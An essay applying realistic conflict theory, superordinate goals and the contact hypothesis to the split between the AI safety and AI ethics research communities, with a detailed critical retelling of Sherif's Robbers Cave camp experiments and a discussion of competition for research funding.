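# Realistic conflict theory, superordinate goals and intergroup contact applied to AI safety and AI ethics

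## The two research communities and what reconciling them would mean

In social psychology, realistic conflict theory is the view that groups become hostile to each other when one group's gain is, or looks like, the other's loss. The remedy most closely tied to the theory is a superordinate goal, which both groups strongly want and neither can reach alone. Another remedy is contact. According to the contact hypothesis, meeting members of another group reduces prejudice against it, especially under conditions such as equal standing and a common task. Researchers developed and tested these ideas on schoolchildren, on ethnic and religious groups, and on strangers in laboratories.

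The AI safety and AI ethics communities look like another case of intergroup conflict. The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with loss of control, catastrophic misuse and other severe risks from increasingly capable AI. The AI ethics community consists of those concerned mainly with bias, injustice, labour, surveillance, accountability and other harms of AI already in use. Nobody appears to have tested any of the theories directly on these two communities. There are a couple of measurements of how far apart they are and a good deal of testimony, but most of what anyone can say about the AI case depends on inferring that a shared goal would reconcile them because it reconciled other groups.

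Newcomers often fail to notice that there are two communities at all. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in a lecture of November 2022 that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" more or less synonymous. Since then, he told his audience, he had learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, retells the story and finds it overdone, though with more truth in it than he would like. (Olle Häggström is a mathematician whose heart, by his own account, is mostly on the safety side.)

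### Who belongs to them

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines came to outthink people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then gave engineers a list of problems to work on. These included reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Many people in the field came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means, or through the overlapping "rationality" community.

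The safety field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts, and many of its arguments appear on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues conducted an ethnographic study of the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks with a shared jargon and some risk of everyone thinking alike, according to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026).

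AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory, and the study of how technology and society shape each other. Its researchers ask whom a deployed system harms and who is accountable for the harm, and they give special weight to the experience of the people affected, as *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes. The field's two main conferences, both started in 2018, are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

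Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the vocabularies of the two literatures. Injustice, facial recognition and the lack of appeal against automated decisions appeared only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks appeared only in the safety papers. They also found a lot of common ground, with both fields publishing on systems whose workings nobody can explain, benchmarks that fail to measure what they are supposed to, weak governance, and how to learn what people value.

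The labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" describe the two communities poorly. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, point out that some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI hold views that people class as "safety", and that someone a machine discriminates against may well call that a safety matter. The older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", are no better. "Near-term" makes one camp sound short-sighted, and Häggström wants to drop "long-term" because by 2024 many forecasters expected the decisive advances within years.

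Many people fit neither label. Someone may think that AI could one day escape human control but doubt that the latest language models are a step in that direction. Someone else may publish on fairness one year and on robustness the next. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) observes that alignment researchers, who try to make systems act on human values, are sometimes counted as a third camp and sometimes as part of either community. The American debate outside research includes still more factions, among them effective accelerationists, a nationalist "tech right" and a populist right, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) uses the phrase "two overlapping communities", which seems about right.

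### How the quarrel became public

The ill feeling reached the newspapers in the spring of 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories did not. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

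The drafters' first note cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had warned about the dangers of ever larger language models. The four did not welcome the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and served its backers' priorities. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

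On 31 March the four published a joint reply (DAIR, 2023) through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded. They accepted several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, and agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters. But they rejected the letter's framing. They saw the talk of "powerful digital minds" as hype that served longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now. They thought the letter neglected the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules that force companies to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

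The policy lists in the two documents overlap a good deal. The pause letter also called for auditing, new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI. The two sides disagreed about the six-month pause, but the anger in the reply is mostly about which dangers should define the subject and who gets to speak for them. The Future of Life Institute seemed relaxed about dissent. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published the same day as the reply, its staff wrote that not every signatory fully agreed with them and that they did not expect consensus.

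Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The press release mentioned the need to address harms that people already feel, but the statement itself did not.

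### What each side holds against the other

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recorded the complaints while the dispute was still heated. They stress that they are describing two caricatures that few real people fit. Their evidence comes from articles, social media posts and anecdotes, and readers cannot check all of it because some references were withheld to protect individuals. Still, theirs is the fullest available list of what people resent.

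Much of the resentment on the ethics side is about disrespect. Safety people have dismissed their concerns as dumb, as squabbles over status, or as less serious than extinction. Companies have fired some ethics researchers for raising problems, and often those same companies now spend heavily on alignment. Ethics researchers have also seen members of the other camp gloat over their press coverage. They regard the safety community as better organised, better at recruiting students and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions, and they believe it diverts money and attention from people suffering now. Some in the safety community dispute that this imbalance exists, and whether the two compete is an empirical question. Ethics researchers also call the safety community's science sloppy, citing its loose analogies to nuclear weapons and its failure to explain how AI would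 cause a catastrophe. They find it telling that extinction worries elites, who are unlikely to suffer AI's smaller harms.

Safety researchers complain that the ethics community dismisses the risk of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument. They believe that if the risk is real, working on bias alone is futile. They say critics resort to name-calling instead of argument, describing their concern as fearmongering, a fetish or a pseudo-religion. Some say that voicing such worries has invited mockery and endangered careers. The harshest charge is that their concern is rooted in racism or eugenics. Critics often make a related case using the acronym TESCREAL, which groups together seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. Safety researchers consider this grouping unfair because the ideas in it are distinct.

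Some of this friction comes from manners. Bristow and colleagues heard of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and bluntly asked people there why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such directness is normal in the safety community, but the people they asked felt interrogated and trusted them less afterwards.

### Two attempts to measure the distance

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. They took 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, nine of them general meetings on machine learning and language processing. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else, which left 6,442. A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics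 list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, using the combined keywords from all of that author's papers. After excluding authors with only one paper, they linked everyone who had written a paper together and found that 83.1% of the links were between two people in the same community.

The 83.1% figure is striking but hard to interpret. The same keyword method classifies 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network as mixed, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated links to those people in the calculation. Their other figures give a hint. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. For every link that crosses the divide, there are therefore about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1%, stay within one community. The figures match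 exactly if the network has no mixed category.

Leaving out the mixed authors would not produce this result, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have shared a paper. Its keywords would have made at least one of them a mixed author. Presumably the mixed half were counted on whichever side they leaned towards. If so, the 83.1% describes leanings, and many of the people it covers have written on both subjects.

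The 51% is somewhat suspect too, because "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list. A fairness paper whose abstract mentions validation therefore gets a safety mark.

Their other results suggest a separation that is real but not enormous. In the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Pairs of ethics researchers are that close even less often, at 15.0%. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. The figure is 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide.

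Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead asked how researchers in one field deal with the other field in their papers. They gathered 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. For the 1,780 safety papers, they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it deals with the other field's positions or with the tension between the two) and on integration (how far it brings the concerns of both into one framework). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. Each paper was assigned to one of four modes based on its two scores. Nineteen papers had no full text online, which left 3,536.

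| Mode | What it means | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Refusing to deal with the substance of the dispute | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Sharing venues and topics while each side keeps to its own agenda | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Stating disagreements openly while working on joint problems | High | High | 59 |
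| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |

The 95.4% figure is weak evidence of mutual avoidance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they measured it by two low scores, which a paper can get simply by sticking to its subject. An engineer who writes about backdoor attacks and never mentions racial bias has not refused anything. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers contain no reference to the other field, but it is hard to know whether that is a lot without a comparison to another pair of neighbouring fields.

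The scoring is shaky in places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including every paper the model had first put into one of the three rare modes but only 100 of those it had classified as disengaged. Their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements, so the higher figures are not fully independent of the model.

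*Measuring the Machine* finds the dispute most visible on social media, at conferences, in preprints, in public wagers between researchers and in the press. But Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who included some, concede that formal papers may miss what happens on social media and on forums such as LessWrong. Reviewers and editors also tend to remove insults before a paper is published. Finding 32 confrontational papers among 3,536 is therefore compatible with either a great deal of hostility or very little.

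### Hostility, avoidance and disagreement

At least three things can keep two research communities apart: hostility, avoidance and reasoned disagreement. The theories from social psychology mainly address hostility, meaning dislike of the other group, contempt for it, and readiness to assume that its members act from bad motives. The gloating and the "pseudo-religion" jibes are examples of this. People may avoid another field because they dislike it, but also because they have different training, different funders and no time. Researchers can also have a reasoned disagreement without disliking or avoiding each other. Bristow and colleagues think the main difference between the communities is arguably how likely they consider AI that escapes control. The safety side expects it to become possible, while the ethics side puts the chance near zero for the foreseeable future.

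The distinction matters because a remedy for hostility may do nothing for the other two. A shared project may lead people to think better of each other, but it gives them no new evidence about whether advanced AI will be controllable. The available data also mix the categories. Some of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify as radical confrontation make the argument, right or wrong, that fears about loss of control credit AI systems with abilities that deployed systems often lack. More of the 32 papers come from the ethics side, an imbalance that has something to do with power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hold that confrontation can be productive and that a healthy field should keep some of its disagreements.

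Psychologists use the terms in-group and out-group to describe what turns a dispute into a conflict between groups. A person's in-group is the group they count as their own, and an out-group is one they count as other. Because this depends on how people see themselves, a keyword search cannot reveal it. An author whom Roytburg and Miller label as pure safety may feel no attachment to the safety community, while someone with a mixed record may be a fierce partisan. Bristow and colleagues describe the quarrel as a nascent "identity-based conflict", and supporting that claim would require evidence of how the people involved see themselves.

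### Three things "reconciliation" could mean

People who call for the two communities to reconcile may mean less hostile attitudes, more cooperation, or a sense of belonging to one group. Each of these can change without the others. Academics and company heads cooperated in signing the one-sentence extinction statement without becoming one group, and colleagues can be friendly for years without writing anything together.

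Measuring attitudes would require a survey. Researchers could anonymously survey members of each community about how warmly they feel towards the other and whether they think its members argue in good faith. They could repeat the survey after a joint workshop or shared campaign, with a comparison group of similar people who took no part. Nobody seems to have done this.

Cooperation is easier to count because it produces joint papers, letters signed by people from both communities, and joint proposals to legislators. The two studies provide a rough baseline, and someone could repeat them in a few years to see whether the share of links between the communities or the number of bridging papers has grown. A rise wouldn't necessarily mean that cooperation had become more widespread, since a few well-connected people could produce it.

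To measure belonging, a survey could ask people which field they name when a stranger asks what they do, and whom they include when they say "we". A person could come to see both communities as "people trying to stop AI from doing harm" and still keep the old label, so a good survey would ask about both the shared identity and the original one. Such a survey hasn't been done either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that fieldwork on the safety community has begun but is still partial, and that comparable work on the ethics community is largely missing.

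They also doubt whether everyone should want the communities to merge, since separate groups can pursue separate lines of inquiry and a forced synthesis might weaken both. They propose only that people from the two fields work on shared problems, such as what an evaluation of an AI system can prove, while leaving the communities and their philosophies as they are. They expect that this joint work would bring the communities closer over time. This is very nearly the superordinate goals hypothesis, but they offer no data on it, because such data would have to come from observing researchers, not from reading their papers.

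## The Robbers Cave experiment

The evidence usually cited to show that joint work can end hostility between groups comes from a boys' summer camp in Oklahoma. In 1954, a team led by the Turkish social psychologist Muzafer Sherif took a group of boys there, most of them eleven years old, set one half against the other, and then looked for a way to make peace. Sherif had spoken out against fascism in Turkey, and he hoped the boys' quarrels would teach him something about conflict between nations, according to *Journey to Robbers Cave* by Jennifer Bazar, assistant director of the National Museum of Psychology, which holds the camp flags, letters and field notes. Sherif ran three such camps, in 1949, 1953 and 1954. Only the last, in Robbers Cave State Park, ended in peace, and it is the one that psychology students learn about.

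### Two groups and a tournament

According to The Pickup, the researchers visited two dozen Oklahoma City schools, where they watched the fifth-graders at recess and went through their records. They wanted ordinary boys, and they chose 22. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) reports that all of them came from stable middle-class families of similar religion, had done well enough at school, and got on better than average with other children. None of them knew each other. If these boys came to hate each other, the cause could not be poverty, religion, a bad home or an old grudge.

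The researchers posed as camp staff. Each group's observer played a senior counsellor and wrote his notes out of sight, while Sherif played the caretaker, "Mr Mussey". The boys did not know about the research. Their parents did, but they did not know that the staff meant to start a conflict.

At first neither group of eleven knew that the other existed. The boys in each group had to work together on hikes, cookouts and overnight camps to get what they wanted, and each group soon had leaders, favourite songs, a flag and places it called its own. One group became the Rattlers and the other the Eagles. Two homesick Eagles then went home, leaving nine. The groups showed some rivalry before any contest. When the Rattlers heard strangers playing on "their" ball field, they took it as an intrusion, and both groups badgered the staff for a match.

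The staff held a four-day tournament between the two groups, with baseball, tug-of-war, touch football, tent-pitching and other events. The winning group would get a trophy, and each of its members would get a medal and a four-bladed knife. The losers would get nothing, so one group's gain was the other's loss.

Sherif and colleagues report that the day before the first game, an Eagle called Myers suggested making friends with the other boys so that nobody would bear a grudge. The next day, before play had started, Myers called one of the Rattlers "Dirty Shirt". For a couple of days the winners still gave three cheers for the losers. But after losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag and hung the scorched remnant back up. The Rattlers then burned the Eagles' flag, and staff had to break up the fights. That night the Rattlers darkened their faces, raided the Eagles'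 cabin and took the jeans of Mason, the Eagles' leader, which they painted orange and used as a flag. The next day the Eagles raided the Rattlers' cabin with sticks and bats, turned over their beds, and then filled socks with rocks in case the Rattlers raided them again. When the Eagles won the tournament, the Rattlers stole the prizes and offered to return them if the Eagles would crawl for them.

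By then the boys were holding their noses when the other group was near, and neither group wanted to eat in the same hall. The groups also remembered the same events differently. In the second tug-of-war both sides sat down and dug in, and the contest went on for another 48 minutes, with the Eagles slowly winning. When the boys were asked the next day how long that had lasted, the median answer was 30 minutes among the Eagles and an hour among the Rattlers. All the Eagles guessed 45 minutes or less, while the Rattlers all guessed at least an hour.

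### Shared meals, then shared problems

The staff first tried simply bringing the groups together. Over about two days they arranged seven meetings, including meals, two short films and a Fourth of July session with firecrackers, and each time they stepped back and let the boys interact. The boys sat with their own group and traded insults with the other. Whenever the Rattlers went through a door first, the Eagles said "Ladies first". At one session a Rattler noticed that his pencil was of the "Eagle" brand and dropped it, and most of his group did the same. At the seventh meeting, a lunch, the boys threw rolls and mashed potato at each other for eight or ten minutes.

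Sherif and colleagues concluded that contact by itself doesn't reduce hostility. That seems right for the kind of contact they arranged, but the meetings came straight after a week of raids, no adult asked for good behaviour, and the first meeting was the second half of a contest for a $5 prize. The team had also predicted that contact would fail in a written plan circulated to the staff before the camp, so the observers who recorded the failure knew what they were supposed to see. Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, a guide for students, says that joint goals also outperformed "communication", but the team never tested communication separately. They had also decided in advance not to try correcting the boys' stereotypes with information or working through the leaders.

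The staff cut off the camp's water on the afternoon of the potato fight. They shut a valve at the tank on the hill, covered it with boulders and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. They told the boys that the fault could be anywhere along the line and that finding it would take about 25 people. Each group searched its own stretches of pipe, and the thirsty boys all met at the tank. They found it nearly full and spent over 45 minutes trying to clear the tap, taking turns with each other's knives. When the water came, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had brought no canteens.

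At supper that evening they threw food at each other again.

The staff next offered to get the film *Treasure Island* but said that it would cost $15 and that the camp could not pay it all. After some haggling, each group agreed to contribute $3.50. Each of the nine Eagles had to pay 39 cents and each of the eleven Rattlers 31, but both sides considered equal shares between the groups fair. The boys sat mostly with their own group during the film. The following day, the groups agreed to take turns going in first for meals.

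The largest change came on a trip to Cedar Lake, 60 miles away. The driver pretended that the truck he was to fetch lunch in would not start. The tug-of-war rope lay in plain view, and the boys tied it to the bumper and pulled. The groups mostly kept to separate ends of the rope on the first pull but were thoroughly mixed on the second. "We won the tug-of-war against the truck!" shouted a Rattler, and an Eagle repeated it. The Eagles had just discussed cooking separately, and their leaders had decided to do so. But when the food arrived, with the meat in one uncut eight-pound piece, the boys began making lunch together while still arguing about whether to. In the afternoon each group found that it had some of the other's tent parts, and they swapped them with hardly a word. When the truck "broke down" again before supper, the boys knew what to do without discussing it.

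The next day the boys all squeezed into one truck for a drive to Arkansas and laughed about the raids. On the last evening they put on skits for each other, though no task required it. Most boys wanted to go home on the same bus. When it stopped for refreshments, the Rattlers spent the $5 they had won in the earlier contest on malted milks for all twenty boys.

The order of these events supports the claim that the effect was cumulative. The good feeling after the water shortage hardly lasted until supper, but after the lake it survived the return to camp. By then, however, the tournament was over and time had passed. The cook had also stopped the food fights by telling the boys that cleaning up left her too little time to make good meals, and the trip took the boys away from the cabins and tables they had fought over. The researchers had no comparison groups that went to the lake without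 a broken truck, so they could not separate the effect of the joint tasks from that of the outing.

### Attitudes before and after

The observers interviewed each boy about his friends and whom he disliked, after the tournament and again at the end of camp. At about the same times, the boys rated both groups on six characteristics, using insults they had shouted at each other, such as "stinkers" and "sneaky", and compliments such as "brave". The figures below come from Sherif and colleagues and combine the categories for favourable ratings after the tournament.

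| Share of each group's answers | Rattlers, after tournament | Rattlers, end of camp | Eagles, after tournament | Eagles, end of camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Choices of most disliked boys that went to the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |
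| Favourable ratings of the other group | 34.9% | 86.3% | 15.4% | 68% |

These changes are large and all in the same direction, but the ratings changed more than the friendships did. The boys had stopped thinking of the other group as stinkers, but they still chose most of their friends from their own group. If a Rattler had picked friends at random from the other nineteen boys, 47% of his choices would have been Eagles, so by the end the Rattlers were not very far from choosing friends without regard to group. An Eagle choosing at random would have picked Rattlers 58% of the time, and the reported figure was 23.2%. The printed counts for the Eagles, 41 choices inside the group and 15 outside, would make it 26.8%, so either the counts or the percentage is a misprint, but the difference matters little here.

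Sherif and colleagues report that most of these changes were statistically significant and that the fall in the Eagles' dislike was borderline. These tests call for some caution because the Rattlers' 99 friendship choices came from eleven boys who had spent the week influencing each other. Treating each choice as independent evidence makes the result look stronger than it is. The study also provides only one pair of groups as evidence on whether joint tasks reconcile groups.

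The ratings also can't confirm that contact failed and joint tasks worked. The boys gave their first set on the first day of the contact meetings and their second on the last day of camp, with none in between, so the before-and-after figures cover the meals and films as well as the joint tasks. The evidence for the difference is what the observers saw, and the food fights make their account easy to believe.

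The group averages do not show what happened to Mason, who became the leader of the Eagles during the tournament because he was the best athlete and the keenest to fight. He later made friends with individual Rattlers, but he still wanted the Eagles to do things by themselves. His group followed him less and less, and by the end he had lost the top position. People who gain status through a conflict may have a personal reason not to want it to end.

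### The other two camps

The 1949 camp was at Winsted, Connecticut, and its groups were the Red Devils and the Bulldogs. The staff let the boys make friends, then deliberately put friends into different groups. The groups still became hostile. To reduce the hostility, the staff had them play together against a softball team from outside. Sherif wrote in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958) that this common enemy had "yielded effective results", but he did not use one again, because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts. Bazar, however, writes that the peace was only temporary, that it came with new hostility towards a third group, and that the boys never resolved their conflict.

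In 1954 Sherif's team did not entirely keep to the decision not to use common enemies. To stop the boys from blaming the staff for the dry taps, the counsellors told them that vandals had tampered with the water system in the past.

The 1953 camp, at Middle Grove in New York State, failed. Its groups were the Panthers and the Pythons, and again the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. Partway through the conflict stage, the boys worked out that the adults were causing the friction, and Sherif called the study off. Sherif and colleagues say so in one sentence of their 1961 book, but in other accounts Sherif wrote vaguely of "unfavorable conditions" and "errors in judgment". In 1995 the psychologist Frances Cherry, reading his footnotes, drew attention to the real reason again.

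Gina Perry, an Australian writer, tells the 1953 story in *The Lost Boys* (2018), drawing on the archive and interviews with former campers. In her account, the competitions left the boys on fairly good terms. The staff then took and damaged their belongings, expecting each group to blame the other, but the boys talked, believed each other's denials and concluded that the staff had done it. Perry also found that the 1954 campers went half a century without knowing they had been in an experiment, and some still had uneasy memories of it.

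### How much of the conflict the staff made

Perry's account seriously weakens the claim that competition alone turned ordinary boys into enemies, because the 1953 camp also had competition and it was apparently not enough. Sherif and colleagues themselves describe a good deal of manipulation by staff at the 1954 camp. They included events that staff would judge, such as cabin inspections and skits, so that they could "juggle points" and keep both groups hoping to win the knives. They rigged the final treasure hunt for the Eagles, fearing that the smaller group might fall apart if it lost. They sent the Rattlers to the ball field early so that they would find their burnt flag before the Eagles arrived. A staff member photographed the Rattlers' night raid, and Mason thought the flash was an attempt to blind the Eagles. After the return raid, a counsellor stopped the Rattlers from attacking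 by suggesting that the Eagles might have made the mess to spoil their cabin inspection, which also gave the Rattlers a nastier motive to attribute to the Eagles.

The study can be defended on several points. The team reported the fixing in print. The plan that Sherif and colleagues wrote before the camp had two sources of friction, a tournament and a set of frustrations that each group would blame on the other, so the study was not designed to test competition by itself. Simplified accounts get this wrong. Hostility also began before the staff had judged a single event. The insults started at the first baseball game, and the Eagles burned the flag after fairly losing a tug-of-war. According to the team, the flag-burning meant that the staff did not need to arrange further provocations, beyond carefully timing when the groups came and went. Even the 1953 failure fits the theory in one respect,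 because the boys turned against whoever seemed to be standing in their way, in that case the staff.

In 1954 the staff built a setting that favoured hostility and protected it once it had begun, although they did not have to invent it. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that competition can make strangers hostile when adults keep the contest close and do little to discourage the rivalry.

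The social psychologist Michael Billig argued in 1976 that there were three groups at the camp, and that the experimenters were the most powerful because they controlled the food, water, prizes and transport. On this reading, the experimenters arranged the competition, which gave the boys a reason to fight, and then the drought, which gave them a reason to stop. This makes the 1953 camp more interesting than a failed run, because the two groups of boys there noticed the third group.

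Tyerman and Spencer (1983) tested the theory on boys who already knew each other well. They observed an English scout troop at its annual camp, where the patrols competed against each other much as the Rattlers and Eagles had. The competition did not produce the hostility that Sherif had found, which shows that a contest between groups need not end in raids. Friendship alone may not explain the difference, because the boys in the 1949 study also had friends on the other side and fell out anyway. A scout troop also has a common name, leaders whom everyone accepts and settled ideas about fair play, and any of these could have prevented hostility.

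### How researchers differ from the boys

The AI safety and AI ethics communities already know each other. Some of their members have written papers together, and others remember particular insults, dismissals and open letters. The scouts' behavior gives some reason to think that familiarity helps, but they had no history of contempt to overcome. The boys at Robbers Cave had held their grudges for less than two weeks when the staff began trying to reconcile them.

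The experimenters also chose boys who were as alike as possible, so the boys had no trouble understanding each other once they began working together. AI safety and AI ethics researchers differ in training, vocabulary and ideas of good manners, and they would have to deal with these differences before a joint project produced any goodwill. The groups at the camp were also roughly equal, and the staff adjusted the scores to keep them that way. Nobody keeps the two research communities equal, and many on the ethics side believe that the safety community has better access to money and influence.

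A more serious difference is that the Rattlers and Eagles had nothing to disagree about before they met. A boy could stop calling the other group "stinkers" without changing his mind about anything else. Researchers who disagree about whether AI is likely to escape human control can't drop the matter so easily. Their disagreement also affects what can count as a shared goal. All the boys got thirsty, whatever they thought of each other, and all of them could see when the water came back. Researchers who disagree about which dangers are real may not agree that there is a problem to solve.

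Finally, the boys could not easily get away from each other. Two had gone home before the tournament, and a few more threatened to, but the rest had to eat in the same hall every day, and the staff could give them another shared problem each time hostility returned. This probably mattered a great deal, because the first joint task achieved so little on its own. Researchers can avoid each other by going to different conferences, publishing elsewhere and declining invitations. A funder who wants the two communities to work together can pay for a workshop, but can't make them stay for the repeated joint tasks that the boys seem to have needed.

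## Competition for money, attention and influence

At Robbers Cave two groups wanted the same trophy, and only one could have it. In 1965 the American psychologist Donald Campbell named the general theory behind the camp studies "realistic group conflict theory". Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, quote his central claim that "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict". "Realistic" means that the groups are fighting over something real, such as land, wages or a trophy, whether or not fighting is a sensible way to get it.

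According to Sherif, when two groups want things that they cannot both have, each finds the other in its way and comes to see it as a threat. The members develop hostile attitudes and unflattering stereotypes, and eventually want nothing to do with the other side. Meanwhile, each group becomes more united. Sherif wrote that during a strike, workers count anyone who is not for the strike as against it, and managers behave in much the same way.

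Sherif argued against psychologists who attributed hostility to frustrated or authoritarian personalities. He cited a count of the wars that major nations fought between 1850 and 1941. Britain had fought the most, with twenty, while Japan had fought nine, and Sherif thought this had more to do with running an empire than with the frustrations of individual Britons. Someone who takes this view of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics will ask what both communities want but can't both have, and will worry less about how arrogant or touchy their members are.

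The theory also predicts that without real conflict or scarcity, people should show neither strong attachment to their own group nor hostility to others. Brewer, in *Ingroup love or outgroup hate*, traces the idea to William Graham Sumner, who argued in 1906 that scarcity forced people to band together against rivals.

### Real and perceived scarcity

The strict version of the theory requires real competition between groups, while a looser version requires only that their members believe they are competing. Much of the evidence on the looser version comes from studies of attitudes to immigrants. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites work by Victoria Esses and colleagues that traced hostility to immigrants to the belief that immigrants gain at residents' expense. It also cites McLaren's 2003 study of 17 European countries, which found that perceiving this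 kind of threat was associated with wanting to expel immigrants. START considers the support strong. But the causation in the survey could run the other way, since people who already dislike immigrants have a motive to say that immigrants take their jobs.

Tajfel and Turner raise a problem for the strict version. Groups at the bottom of a social order have often thought well of the groups above them, although they had the most to complain about. When some of these groups became more militant in the 1960s and 1970s, they were often less deprived than before. Apparently a group can be deprived for a long time without becoming hostile, until its members start to think the arrangement is unfair.

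The two versions predict different effects when the resource grows. According to *Realistic Group Conflict Theory*, a BCcampus textbook chapter, two foraging groups will not come into conflict if there is enough food for both. So if the competition is real, a bigger supply should reduce hostility, as long as enough of it reaches both groups. If the competition is mainly perceived, a bigger supply will help only if people notice it and believe they will get some. It could even increase hostility if the most visible part of the growth goes to the other side.

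Growth does not make a good less scarce if the good is a rank or a share. Tajfel and Turner note that realistic conflict theory treats prestige as a scarce resource, like wealth or power. Two fields cannot both be the more respected one, even if respect for both grows.

The AI safety and AI ethics communities might compete for research funding, jobs, public attention and policy influence. One community's gain in any of these is a loss to the other only if the other would otherwise have had some of it.

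### Research funding

Bristow and colleagues recorded an argument over whether the safety community is better off than the ethics community. Funding totals could settle that, but they couldn't show whether the safety community takes money from the ethics community. Suppose a philanthropist becomes interested in AI because she fears human extinction. If the safety community had never approached her, she might have funded pandemic preparedness rather than fairness research. But if a national research council has a fixed budget for "responsible AI", every grant to one community leaves less money for the other.

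Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the whole divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding. They also say that the communities have fundamentally different funding sources, which would limit how much money either could take from the other. They did not measure funding, but they list it among the factors that may be the main drivers of the most confrontational work. The strict theory predicts that hostility will be greatest among people who apply to the same funders and will fade when those funders have more to give, but this has not yet been tested.

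Even where the budget is fixed, attacking the rival can be a bad way of competing. Take a fund of 100 that two communities share equally. One of them attacks the other's work as worthless and persuades the funder to raise its share from 50% to 55%. (The figures are invented.)

| | Fund | Attacker receives | Other side receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| One side attacks, fund unchanged | 100 | 55 | 45 |
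| One side attacks, fund shrinks | 80 | 44 | 36 |

If the fund stays at 100, the attacker gains 5. But a funder who hears experts in a field call each other charlatans may spend some of the money elsewhere. If the fund shrinks to 80, the attacker's 55% is worth 44, which is 6 less than it had before the quarrel. The attacker breaks even if the fund falls to about 91, so it gains only if the fund shrinks by less than about 9%.

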